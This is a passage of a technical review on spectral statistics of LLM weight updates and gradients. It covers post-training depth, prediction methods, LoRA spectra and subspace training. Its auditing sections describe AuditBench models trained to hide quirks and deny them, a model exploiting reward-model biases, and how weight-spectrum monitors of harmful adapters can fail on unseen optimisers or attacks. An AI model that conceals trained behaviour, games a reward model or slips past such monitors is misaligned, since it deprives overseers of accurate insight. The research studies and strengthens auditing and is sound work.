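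Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, removed those matching components from the updates of 25 post-training stages that had improved a model's mathematics scores. In 24 of them, the average score on five benchmarks stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained model's. The exception, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the answers of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points and often kept reconsidering its work at length without reaching an answer.

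This test is weaker than it may seem, because in an unstructured update to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the matching components would hold about 0.1% of the energy. Removing so little would probably do little harm, whatever the components encode. But if most of the gain lies in the other components, the effective rank of $W$ is a poor way to detect it.

*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-training multiplies the singular values of a weight matrix by nearly the same factor. Exactly uniform scaling would leave the effective rank unchanged, however large the factor.

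The size of the update varies much more between models. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports average updates ranging from 0.6% of the weights' size in Mistral v0.3 to 11–16% in Llama 3.2, and links the larger updates to heavier reinforcement learning. But size does not show whether post-training is superficial either, because Altaf's random updates were exactly as large as the real ones.

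Altaf concludes only that this measurement cannot show whether post-training is deep. Other tests do not use the weights' spectrum. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how long a program, in bits, is needed to bring a model to a given score. After post-training, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 needed much shorter programs to perform well, and extra length beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. This fits the idea that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. However, both models saw training data for the two main tasks during post-training, which could explain part of the effect.

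### An edit based on effective rank

Wu and colleagues also used effective rank to modify models. Their method, Timber, splits the update $\Delta W$ into its singular directions and rounds its effective rank up to a whole number $K$. It keeps the $K$ strongest directions unchanged and multiplies the rest by a factor $\lambda$ below 1. They want to move the instruct model partway back to its base model, which they expect to make its answers more varied without making them worse.

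Average scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.38 to 1.71 points in all seven models. These gains are hard to distinguish from chance. Wu and colleagues report the average for each of the three values of $\lambda$ they tried, and the headline score always equals the highest of the three. They say they chose $\lambda$ on a separate mathematics test, but for Qwen3-0.6B the scores they show on that test are best at 0.5, while the headline result matches 0.8. With the recommended value of 0.2, this model's gain is 0.29 points instead of 1.26.

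Timber's comparison with other edits gives an idea of the noise. On Qwen3-8B, eight of these edits simply deleted the update's weakest directions, keeping at least 95% of its energy. Their average scores ranged from 73.84 to 74.58 in no clear order. This spread of 0.74 points is almost as large as Timber's gain of 0.75 on the same model.

The edit is also very small, because the effective rank of an update is close to its noise value, which makes the cutoff high. Altaf found that the edit leaves 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy untouched in Qwen3-0.6B. Altaf compared Timber with a version that uses the stable rank as its cutoff, and with multiplying the whole update by about 0.75, which shrinks it as much as the stable-rank version does. These are the changes on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, in percentage points with 95% intervals. Pass@8 is the share of problems that a model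 solves at least once in eight attempts, and pass@1 is its average accuracy on a single attempt.

| Edit | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Timber, $\lambda=0.2$ | 0.0 (−0.8 to 0.8) | 0.2 (−1.4 to 1.8) |
| Timber, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.7 (0.0 to 1.6) | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |
| Stable-rank cutoff, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.6 (−0.5 to 1.7) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) |
| Whole update × 0.75 | 3.4 (2.4 to 4.5) | 2.7 (1.1 to 4.2) |

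Shrinking the whole update worked best, so on this benchmark the choice of directions brought no benefit.

*Timber* did not include GSM8K, so Altaf also used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Wu and colleagues had reported their largest gain for this model on that benchmark, from 23.7% to 28.8%. Altaf measured 25.9% without an edit, and Timber changed this score by less than a point at each of the three values of $\lambda$, with intervals of about three points either way. These results rule out a gain of five points under Altaf's conditions, but not a gain of one to three.

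Altaf tested under different conditions from Wu and colleagues, writing a new prompt, drawing four answers per question instead of making three full runs, and stopping answers at 2,048 tokens instead of 8,192. Doubling the limit for the recommended setting gave a change of −0.3 points (−3.5 to 3.0), so cutting answers short probably did not hide a gain. Wu and colleagues also report improvements in the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, but Altaf did not test that mode.

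Uniform scaling does not reliably improve results either. It lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 3.1 points (−7.1 to 0.9), although the model solved more of the questions at least once in four attempts. When Wu and colleagues tried it on Llama-3.2-1B, multiplying the update by 0.95 raised the average score slightly, from 27.60 to 27.85, and multiplying by 0.80 lowered it to 25.96. Timber scored 28.32 on that model. If the tail there also holds about 1% of the energy, Timber moves the weights about as far as a uniform factor of 0.92, which would have scored roughly 27.4. Timber's lead over that estimate is the best evidence for choosing directions by effective rank, but it comes from one small model and has no interval.

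Wu and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Altaf by early December 2026. In a talk a year earlier, *Rethinking LLM Post-train at Weight Level*, Wu (2025) suggested three reasons why weights remain so similar: penalties for moving away from the original model, much less data than in pretraining, and the small steps of on-policy training. All three are reasons to expect a small update, and a random update of the same size also leaves the effective rank of the weights almost unchanged.

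## Prediction: what the statistics can identify in advance or afterwards

A statistic can be useful for prediction even if nobody knows what it means. Altaf's controls do not rule out useful predictions, since they mostly compared averages over a whole model, whereas a classifier can combine the values from every layer. The prediction is useful if it works on held-out cases and beats one based on something simpler, such as the loss or text length.

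Researchers often evaluate a classifier by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### The outcome of a training run

In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) predict a model's score after fine-tuning from features of the data set and of the first 100 training steps. They ran more than 1,300 LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, varying the data, learning rate and batch size, and measured each model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Of the 24 features, 14 describe the data set, such as its size and share of near-duplicates. The other ten come from the 100-step trial and include gradient sparsity, the share of gradient entries smaller than $10^{-6}$, and gradient consistency, the average cosine between successive gradients.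 A set of decision trees predicts the score from these features.

These are the root-mean-square errors on 370 held-out runs, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| Extrapolation of the trial's validation loss | 7.43 |
| 14 data features | 3.50 |
| 10 trial features | 3.38 |
| Slope of the trial's loss curve | 3.33 |
| Scores of small models (ProxyLM) | 2.11 |
| All 24 features | 1.47 |

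The reported correlations imply that always predicting the average score would give an error of about 17 points, so every method in the table has some predictive value. But the ten trial features together did no better than one of them alone, the slope of the loss curve. Adding the trial features to the data features did improve predictions. Testing the data features with only the loss slope added would show whether the gradient statistics contribute anything, but this comparison is missing.

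Luo and colleagues removed features only in these two large groups, so neither gradient sparsity nor gradient consistency has its own score. In their analysis of feature importance, loss stability and the flatness of the loss surface ranked highest.

The fixed threshold also makes sparsity depend on the size of the gradient. Suppose the entries are Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $2\times10^{-6}$ in batches of 8. Increasing the batch size to 32 halves the standard deviation and raises the share of entries with absolute value below $10^{-6}$ from 38% to 68%. The normalised ℓ1/ℓ2 ratio stays at 0.80, so the gradient is no more concentrated. The cosine between successive gradients also depends on batch size. If single examples have an average cosine of 0.01, the averaging formula gives 0.07 for batches of 8 and 0.24 for batches of 32. Both batch sizes occur in these runs, and batch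 size is not among the 24 features, so the two statistics may improve prediction partly because they reflect batch size.

More than half of the held-out models scored below 50%, and one that Luo and colleagues examine in detail scored 20.2%, worse than guessing among four options. The predictor is good at catching such failures. If developers wanted only runs that reach 55%, it would keep 94.5% of those runs and save 58% of the compute. It is less useful for finding the best runs. Only 2.9% of runs reached 70%, and about seven in ten of the runs it would select at that threshold fell short.

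The held-out runs are a random sample, and many of the data sets are variants of the same public collections, so a held-out run may closely resemble runs in the training set. Luo and colleagues also trained new predictors for two other models, using a few hundred runs each. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the error was 5.02 points, compared with 6.76 for ProxyLM. For Qwen2-0.5B, it was 3.75, compared with 4.00 for ProxyLM. Luo and colleagues don't expect a predictor trained on one model to work unchanged on another.

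### Whether a model can answer a question

GRADE, the method of Wang and colleagues, applies stable rank to single questions. In each layer, it computes a stable rank from the gradient of the last feed-forward matrix and divides it by the stable rank of the activations entering that matrix. The idea is that the gradient reflects the knowledge the model would need to acquire, and the activations reflect the knowledge it is already using.

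The algebra gives a plainer interpretation. Let $X$ have one row for each token's activation and $\Delta$ one row for each token's output error, so that the gradient is $G=\Delta^\top X$. GRADE first expresses the gradient in terms of the activations, by computing

$$C=(XX^\top)^{+}\,X\,G^\top G\,X^\top\,(XX^\top)^{+},$$

where $^+$ denotes the pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that exists for any matrix. If we substitute $\Delta^\top X$ for $G$, and the tokens' activations are linearly independent, everything involving $X$ cancels and leaves $C=\Delta\Delta^\top$. The numerator of the ratio therefore depends only on the errors. This removes the concentration that gradients inherit from activations, and the ratio compares how varied the errors are with how varied the activations are.

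One version is computed before the model answers, from its uncertainty about the next token. The other lets the model answer and computes the loss on that answer as though it were correct. In the first version, only the final token has an error in the last layer, so the numerator of that layer's ratio is always 1. The ratio is therefore the reciprocal of the activations' stable rank and contains no information from the gradient.

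A small neural network receives the ratios from all layers and learns to predict whether the model can answer. For the labels, Wang and colleagues sampled five or ten answers to each question and left out questions with mixed results, which makes the task somewhat easier. These are some AUROC values for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Questions | Entropy of the answer | Hidden-state probe (Align-P) | GRADE before answering | GRADE after answering |
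|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.643 | 0.793 | 0.888 | 0.841 |
| HotpotQA | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.810 | 0.857 |
| MMLU | 0.728 | 0.506 | 0.751 | 0.778 |
| MATH | 0.704 | 0.607 | 0.841 | 0.962 |

GRADE clearly contains usable information, although on MMLU its lead over entropy, which needs no training, is only 0.05.

Input length could explain part of the result. On HotpotQA questions that the model got wrong even with a retrieved document in the prompt, length had a correlation of 0.59 with the stable rank of the hidden states, 0.36 with that of the gradient and 0.18 with the ratio of the two. Using the ratio therefore reduces the correlation with length, but the network receives a ratio from every layer, and many inputs that are each weakly related to length can together predict it well. Wang and colleagues report no baseline that uses only the lengths of the question and answer.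 Such a baseline would be especially informative for mathematics, where a model may write more on problems it has difficulty solving.

Their best evidence against a length effect is a transfer test. On Natural Questions, the AUROC was 0.83 after training on long inputs and testing on short ones, and 0.84 the other way round. Length differences between the two groups can't explain these scores, though length still varies within each group.

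In any one layer, answerable and unanswerable questions have very similar ratios, so a high ratio is not itself a sign of missing knowledge. A simple cutoff on the middle layer, the last layer or the average does much worse than the network, which has learned some pattern across layers that nobody has yet explained.

Wang and colleagues also collected 500 questions to which the model kept giving the same wrong answer. GRADE marked 72.6% of them as unanswerable, compared with 67.5% for the hidden-state probe and 32.8% for entropy. But the set contains only wrong answers, so a detector that called every question unanswerable would score 100%. The comparison needs a matching set of confident correct answers.

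### Whether a text was in the pretraining data

Developers and copyright holders sometimes want to know whether a model saw a particular text in pretraining. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector for this called GDS. It attaches an untrained LoRA adapter to the model and computes the gradient of each $B$ matrix for one text. It summarises each gradient with eight numbers. Four describe concentration in a broad sense, including the share of the total absolute size that comes from the largest tenth of the entries and the share of entries below $10^{-6}$. The other four describe the gradient's size and whether its largest entries lie near the middle or the edge of the matrix. A small neural network trained on 30% of the labelled texts then classifies the other 70%.

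The method is motivated by a fine-tuning experiment on LLaMA-7B, in which repeated training on the same books made each epoch's changes smaller and pushed more of them below $10^{-6}$. The paper interprets this as a move towards a small core of parameters. But the largest tenth of the changes consistently made up 26–27% of the total absolute size, and Gaussian noise would give 26%, so by that measure the changes were hardly concentrated. The overall decrease in size is enough to explain why more changes fell below a fixed threshold.

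On LLaMA-7B the detector nevertheless scored very well. WikiMIA consists of Wikipedia texts and ArxivTection of scientific papers.

| Method | WikiMIA | WikiMIA without years | ArxivTection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Least expected tokens (Min-K%++) | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Score change after fine-tuning (FSD) | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| GDS | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The middle column shows a weakness of the benchmark. The WikiMIA texts that the models had not seen all date from 2023, so a classifier can separate seen from unseen texts by date. Deleting the years lowered the AUROC of GDS from 0.96 to 0.84, and the remaining words may still indicate the period. Perplexity is also an easy baseline to beat, because it is a single number and uses no labels, while GDS learns from labelled examples and uses eight numbers for every adapted matrix. A classifier trained on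 the words alone, without access to the model, would show how much of the score depends on the model's memory.

GDS transfers poorly between the two data sets. It scored 0.66 when trained on ArxivTection and tested on WikiMIA, and 0.68 in the other direction. Perplexity does slightly better on both without any training. On MIMIR, a harder benchmark in which seen and unseen texts are more alike, GDS scored 0.91 for code from GitHub, but only 0.64 for Wikipedia and 0.59 for general web pages.

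The share of near-zero entries differed more between seen and unseen texts than any other feature. Removing it lowered the AUROC only from 0.96 to 0.94 on WikiMIA and from 0.97 to 0.96 on ArxivTection, so the other features contain much of the same information. One would expect this if the feature mostly reflects gradient size, because a model makes smaller errors on familiar text and more entries then fall below the threshold.

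### The spectrum of a LoRA update

In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained two sizes of RoBERTa on three language-understanding tasks, with LoRA ranks from 1 up to the full width of the layer. The stable rank of the update, measured after training, stayed in a narrow range as the nominal rank rose. Some of the gap between nominal and stable rank would appear without any learning, since the product of two random square matrices in a layer 768 wide has a stable rank of about 114.

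They also found that validation accuracy was good while the stable rank of the whole matrix, $W+\Delta W$, stayed close to that of the pretrained matrix, and declined once the stable rank passed a threshold. The threshold differed between tasks and models, so one can't use it to judge a new run without first measuring accuracy on similar ones. A large update would also shift the stable rank of $W+\Delta W$ more than a small one with a spectrum of the same shape. The size of the update is therefore the simple baseline to beat, and might predict the decline equally well.

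The entropy effective rank can stay nearly constant throughout training. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tracked it during a preference-training run on Qwen2.5-0.5B with LoRA rank 64. The median was 43.6 at step 31, 41.5 at step 93, 42.6 at step 217 and 42.0 at step 837. Random rank-64 factors would give roughly 60, so the update is somewhat concentrated, but the effective rank is of little use for telling an early checkpoint from a late one.

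The strongest directions of an update are more informative about behaviour. Zhang and colleagues trained one DPO adapter on data that favoured quick extraction and simple calculation, and another on data that favoured multi-step reasoning. They split each update into its 16 strongest directions (the head) and the remaining 48 (the tail). Applying only the head produced most of the visible change in the model's answers, while applying only the tail left the model close to its starting point. When they combined the head of one adapter with the tail of the other, the result behaved most like the adapter that had supplied the head.

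Size may explain this, because the head holds the largest singular values by definition. Enlarging the tail until it matched the head would test that explanation. The tail also matters during training. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the 16 strongest directions after every step, the model fell well short of the fully trained one, especially on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

They also gave each prompt the preference pair from another prompt. Performance fell sharply when every pair was shuffled, but they did not measure the spectrum. In Altaf's half-swapped DPO control, the spectrum hardly changed.

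### Looking for hidden behaviour

If a few directions dominate an update, keeping only those might show an auditor what the model was trained to do. Auditors can test this on AuditBench, a set of 56 LoRA-trained models, each with one of 14 hidden quirks and further trained not to admit to it. In one of the adapters, most matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2. Auditors reduced every matrix in all 56 adapters to its strongest direction, asked each resulting model 15 general questions, and gave the replies to another language model, which had ten guesses at the quirk.

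The guesses included the right one for 85–98% of the models that learned their quirk from synthetic documents describing it, but for only 18–38% of those that learned it from example conversations. The auditors suggested that the strongest direction holds the quirk and the weaker ones hold the concealment training, but called this speculative. The document-trained adapters did have lower stable ranks. However, those models also confessed much more often before the concealment training (59% against 10.5%), which alone could explain why the guesses were more accurate for them.

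Keeping one direction also makes the update smaller, and that alone might weaken the concealment. Shrinking the full adapter to the same size would help test this, particularly since uniform shrinking did better than Timber's choice of directions on GSM8K. In another model, trained to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, the matrices had higher stable ranks. Keeping only the strongest direction revealed none of the biases, and keeping the top two or three revealed three of them.

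### Identifying the training objective

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, asked whether what an adapter was trained for can be identified from its weights alone. The study used 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten "healthy" adapters were trained with SFT on good answers. Others were trained with DPO on reversed preferences, so the model learned to prefer either the more harmful or the less helpful answer. Paul built a third kind without training, by writing directions from the model's hidden states into the adapter matrices.

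A logistic regression trained on 23 adapters perfectly separated the healthy from the altered ones in a test set of 11. Its features for each layer were the size of the update, the shape of the update's spectrum (including stable rank), and the cosines between its strongest output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. But all the healthy adapters came from SFT and the altered ones did not, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the training method. DPO adapters trained on the correct preferences would control for this.

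The comparison between the two DPO objectives is fairer because only the preference data differed. The AUROC was again 1.00, but the test set had only five adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, random scores would rank them perfectly one time in ten. The DPO adapters also shared a random seed and used only 200 training examples, differing mainly in the number of steps. Adapters with the same objective are therefore probably close to snapshots of a single run, and the classifier may have picked up traces of the particular training examples rather than the objective. Testing the classifier on adapters trained on new samples of preference data would settle this.

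Stable rank contributed little to these results. The classifier's average weight on the direction features was ten times that on spectrum shape and thirty times that on size. In an earlier pilot, the harmful and healthy adapters differed most in behaviour after 600 steps. At that point, the harmful adapters' average stable rank, effective rank and norm were all within 4% of the healthy values, but the pattern across layers still separated the two groups.

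Paul then tested the models on 330 harmful requests. The healthy adapters complied with 11.2% on average, and the adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6%. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between compliance and the classifier's estimated probability that an adapter was altered was 0.72. Paul points out that this correlation mostly reflects the difference between two groups, because the healthy adapters all had probabilities near 0.001 and the DPO ones near 0.999. The adapters trained to be less helpful had equally high probabilities but complied with only 15.3%.

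Within the harmful group, the norm of the update and the number of training steps each ranked the adapters by compliance almost perfectly, with correlations of about 0.99 and 0.986. An auditor who receives an adapter can measure its norm but not its training steps, so the norm could still be useful if the auditor already knows what kind of adapter it is.

### Why success need not transfer

The DPO-trained classifier failed on the adapters that Paul built without training, giving every one of them a lower probability of being altered than any DPO adapter (AUROC 0.00). These adapters' updates are effectively rank one, unlike those produced by many gradient steps. They also made the model write gibberish, so they represent a working attack poorly, but they show how badly a classifier can fail on a kind of update it has not seen.

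Less drastic changes could also make a monitor fail. Suppose harmful adapters have an average stable rank of 2 and harmless ones 3, and a monitor flags anything below 2.5. If a new optimiser doubles both values, the harmful adapters have 4 and the monitor passes them all. The statistic would still rank the new adapters perfectly, but setting a new cutoff would require labelled examples from the new optimiser. This concern is realistic because Muon makes the singular values of a LoRA update grow more evenly, according to earlier work cited in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

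Changing the LoRA rank has a similar effect, because it changes the highest stable rank an update can have. Longer answers or more training steps can also shift the spectrum by more than the difference a classifier is meant to detect. Dividing the statistic by a noise baseline for the same rank and matrix shape would correct for some of this, but not for the effects of the optimiser or the data.

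Direction features avoid the problem of scale, but they depend on the base model. A direction in one model's query matrix has no counterpart at the same position in a separately pretrained model, so an average of healthy Llama adapters can't serve as a reference for Qwen. Even with the same base model, the reference depends on the data and method used to train the healthy adapters.

A random split of adapters from one recipe can't expose any of these failures. A more demanding test would hold out every adapter trained with a particular optimiser, LoRA rank or data source, and fix the cutoff before looking at the held-out adapters.

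## Interventions: acting on the concentrated directions

A statistic can predict something about a model even if the concentrated part of the gradient contributes nothing to learning. To test whether that part contributes, researchers have to change training, for example by removing the concentrated part from every step and checking whether the model still learns.

### The claim that training happens in a tiny subspace

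*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) compared the gradient with the directions in which the loss curves most. These directions are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. In a network that sorts images into $k$ classes, about $k$ eigenvalues are usually much larger than the rest. Researchers now call the space spanned by the top $k$ eigenvectors the dominant subspace, and the space orthogonal to it the bulk.

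Gur-Ari and colleagues trained small image classifiers with SGD and measured the share of the gradient's energy in the dominant subspace. The share started low and soon rose close to 1, although the subspace had only ten dimensions. After about a hundred steps the subspace changed little, but the space spanned by the next ten eigenvectors kept changing.

This kind of concentration concerns the direction of the whole flattened gradient, so it differs from that of a low-rank gradient matrix. It is closer to the concentration of a stack of gradients from many mini-batches. *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) reports an experiment in which the ten strongest directions of the Hessian almost coincided with the ten strongest directions of such a stack.

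A small gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss by about $\eta\|g\|_2^2$. If nearly all of the gradient's energy lies in the dominant subspace, a step confined to that subspace should lower the loss by nearly as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues wrote only that gradient descent "may happen mostly in this subspace", and they noted that the argument relies on a linear approximation of the loss over a step.

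One of their results also suggests that the concentration depends little on what the network learns. To save computation, they measured the cosine between $g$ and $Hg$, where $H$ is the Hessian, instead of computing eigenvectors. They estimated that a random vector in the dominant subspace would score about 0.87. Classifiers trained on real labels scored 0.89 to 0.97, and classifiers trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, still scored 0.86.

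### Keeping or removing the dominant part

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested the claim directly. They trained three small networks with SGD, two on 5,000 images each and a transformer on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Once the dominant part made up more than 95% of the gradient's length, or about 90% of its energy, they switched to one of two modified versions of SGD. One kept only the dominant part of each step, and the other removed that part, leaving the bulk. They recomputed the dominant subspace at every step.

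When training used only the dominant part of the gradient, the training loss stopped falling and in the long run crept upwards. Removing the dominant part let the loss fall about as well as under ordinary SGD, so the remainder, with roughly a tenth of the gradient's energy, produced nearly all the reduction in loss. Both networks still had plenty to learn at the switch, when training accuracy was about 53% for the image network on CIFAR-10 and about 69% for the transformer.

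### Why steep directions fill the gradient

The explanation that Song, Ahn and Yun propose is a loss surface shaped like a long valley, with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. Their model of it has two weights:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\,(1000x^2+y^2).$$

The gradient is $(1000x,\,y)$. At the point (0.01, 0.5) it equals (10, 0.5), so the $x$ direction holds 99.75% of its energy. Yet $x$ is only 0.01 from its optimum, and nearly all the remaining distance to the minimum is in $y$.

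Batch noise keeps $x$ from settling. In the model, each SGD step uses either $L+100xy$ or $L-100xy$, chosen at random, and the two average out to $L$. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a step shrinks $x$ by a tenth and then adds or subtracts $0.01y$. When $y$ is 0.5, this keeps $x$ typically about 0.011 from the valley floor. Meanwhile, $y$ shrinks by 0.01% per step on average and takes about 6,900 steps to halve.

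The argument is therefore correct for a single step. A step in the $x$ direction does lower the loss, but the noise in the following steps raises it again, so only the movement along $y$ lasts.

In this model, the gradient and the update are concentrated in different directions. Suppose training starts on the valley floor at (0, 1). After 6,900 steps, $y$ has moved by 0.5 and $x$ by about 0.01. The $x$ direction accounts for 99.8% of the energy of a typical gradient but only about 0.05% of the energy of the update. The strongest direction in a set of gradients may therefore make up very little of the total update they produce.

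Real networks behaved as the valley model predicts. When Song, Ahn and Yun switched from SGD to gradient descent on the full data set, which has no batch noise, the dominant share of the gradient dropped to almost zero at once. When they switched in the other direction, it jumped back to almost 1. But the two methods took nearly the same path through weight space, so the dominant share is a poor guide to what the network is learning.

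Even without noise, a large learning rate can make steep directions dominate the gradient. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and the curvature is 19, each step multiplies the distance from the valley floor by $1-0.1\times19=-0.9$, so the weights jump across the valley and land almost as high on the other side. The gradient stays large and reverses at every step. Above a curvature of 20, the jumps would grow. When Song, Ahn and Yun trained a network on handwritten digits at this learning rate, the largest curvature rose to about 20 and stayed near it. The part of the gradient along the steep directions again made up most of the gradient but did not lower the loss. A matrix of such gradients would have a low rank, but consecutive gradients would have a negative cosine.

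### Other tests of the dominant part

Rescaling the dominant part gives the same result as removing it. In *BSFA* (2025), rescaling the dominant part of each step hardly changed how fast the loss fell, while rescaling the bulk part changed it markedly. *DOME* (2025) reports that a small image classifier reached a slightly lower training loss and higher accuracy with the dominant part removed.

The dominant part does affect the curvature during training. Song, Ahn and Yun found that steps confined to it reduce the curvature, while steps without it let the curvature rise faster than under SGD. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* describes lowering the curvature as the dominant part's main role. Removing it for a whole run might therefore take the model to a region of higher curvature, where a previously safe learning rate is too high.

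Fine-tuning usually uses Adam, whose steps are much less aligned with the dominant subspace. Song, Ahn and Yun computed an effective learning rate for each subspace by comparing the movement and the gradient within it. For a transformer trained with Adam and momentum, this rate averaged 0.0004 in the dominant subspace and 2.7 in the bulk. Confining Adam's steps to the dominant subspace still stopped the loss from falling.

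The gap between gradient and step also appears in language models. *AMUSE* (2026) tracked a 124-million-parameter Llama model during pretraining with Muon, using the 30 directions of highest curvature as the dominant subspace. These directions made up a large part of the gradient but only about 1% of the steps. However, *AMUSE* only measured this gap. Removing the dominant part while fine-tuning a pretrained language model would be a more relevant test here than any of these studies.

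Training in a small subspace can still work. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) chose directions by how a small change in the starting weights affects the trained weights. Training confined to about 1,000 directions along which such changes shrink, or about 750 along which they grow, did little harm to the final test loss. Training confined to directions that the original run had left almost untouched made no progress. The paper also calls these last directions the "bulk", but they span a different space from the bulk in Song, Ahn and Yun, so the two results don't contradict each other.

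### Restricting the gradient to three directions

Removing a concentrated component can also have no effect. *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) studied grokking in a two-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 97. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, becomes accurate on new ones.

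Xu stacked the gradients of the attention weights from the last 20 checkpoints and took the three strongest directions. Moving the weights along these directions changed a measure of the network's features up to 220 times as much as moving them along random directions, averaged over three runs. Xu then altered the attention gradients before Adam processed them and let the rest of the network train normally.

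| Change to the attention gradients | Steps until grokking |
|---|---|
| None | 3,358 |
| Remove the three measured directions | 3,300 |
| Remove three random directions | 3,358 |
| Keep only the three measured directions | 1,525 |
| Keep only three random directions | 1,425 |

Each figure is the average of three runs. Removing the measured directions made almost no difference, and keeping them did no better than keeping random ones. Xu concludes that the speed-up is "rank-specific, not direction-specific", and that the measured directions show where features form but are not necessary for them to form.

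The experiment does not fully support the first half of that conclusion. Xu drew three new random directions at every step from the space of all 131,072 attention weights, so over 1,425 steps the update could span more than 4,000 directions, not just three. Three random directions also retain only about 0.002% of the gradient's energy. Adam enlarges what remains, but the resulting steps are mostly noise. By a rough calculation that ignores Adam's rescaling, even if the gradient never changed, it would account for only 3% of the energy of the accumulated steps.

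So in the fastest condition, the attention weights received little besides random steps and weight decay, which shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step at Xu's settings. The network may have grokked sooner because its attention layers stopped learning from the gradient, rather than because low rank helps. Freezing those layers, or moving them by pure noise of the same size, would test this. Keeping 30 or 300 directions instead of three would also test it, since only a trend with the number of directions could show that the number matters. Xu found that without weight decay, no version grokked within 8,000 steps, but leaves the cause of the speed-up open.

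The experiment also shows that the optimiser can make an intervention's results misleading. When Xu removed the measured directions after Adam had computed its step, grokking came 1.21 times sooner, but this effect disappeared when Xu removed them from the gradient beforehand. The earlier grokking was not reliable evidence that the directions mattered, because Adam's running averages still contained them in the first version.

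Another grokking study, *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), replaced one weight matrix with a product of two matrices, as LoRA does for updates. The network grokked 7 to 8 times sooner than the original, even when the product could have full rank. Writing a matrix as a product changes how it trains, so isolating the effect of rank requires comparing a low-rank product with a full-rank product rather than with an ordinary matrix.

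Some methods save memory in language-model training by projecting each gradient onto its strongest singular directions. *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026) describes a method called GoLore that uses randomly chosen subspaces instead.

### Dividing LoRA rank between layers

Some engineers use gradient statistics to decide where a model needs more capacity. LoRA users normally give every adapter the same rank, which may waste parameters if some layers need more capacity than others. *GoRA* uses gradients to choose the ranks, and reports a gain of 5.13 points over standard LoRA when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B for mathematics. It also uses gradients to set the adapters' starting weights, so the gain may not come entirely from the ranks.

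Sawant (2026), in *When Gradient Importance Lies*, tried a similar allocation under GRPO. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and the task GSM8K. Sawant first trained it with rank 32 in every layer and recorded the average size of the adapter gradients in each of the 28 layers. A second run gave each layer a rank in proportion to that size, with the same total. These are the accuracies on 200 test problems:

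| Adapter ranks | Trainable parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 66.0% |
| 32 in every layer | 36.9 million | 74.5% |
| Proportional to gradient size (20–40) | 36.9 million | 70.0% |
| Random (16–48) | 36.9 million | 67.5% |
| Proportional, smaller total (12–31) | 25.8 million | 65.0% |

The gap between uniform and proportional ranks is nine problems out of 200, and each allocation was run only once. If the two samples are treated as independent, a 95% interval for the gap runs from about −4 to 13 percentage points. Training rewards were nearly identical for all the allocations. The experiment therefore found no benefit and gives only weak evidence of harm. Sawant calls the result preliminary for the same reasons.

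The random allocation is also an imperfect control. Sawant describes it as the proportional ranks in shuffled order, but its ranks range from 16 to 48, while the proportional ranks range only from 20 to 40. It may have done worse because its ranks were more extreme.

Sawant also found that a layer's rank affects the size of its gradient. When ranks were assigned at random, the correlation between a layer's rank and its share of the total gradient size was 0.972. Sawant describes a feedback loop in which layers with more capacity receive larger gradients and then look more important.

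Much of this follows from the algebra of LoRA. The gradient for $B$ is $GA^\top$ up to a constant, and its energy is a sum of $r$ terms, one for each row of $A$. Sawant kept the constant the same in every layer, so the size of the gradient for $B$ should grow roughly as $\sqrt r$ even if the full gradient $G$ does not change. Applying this scaling to the shares measured at rank 32 predicts the new shares quite well.

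| Layer | New rank | Share at rank 32 | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 3.09% | 3.78% | 4.21% |
| 10 | 16 | 3.93% | 2.78% | 2.85% |
| 18 | 40 | 4.53% | 5.06% | 5.12% |
| 24 | 20 | 2.23% | 1.76% | 1.71% |

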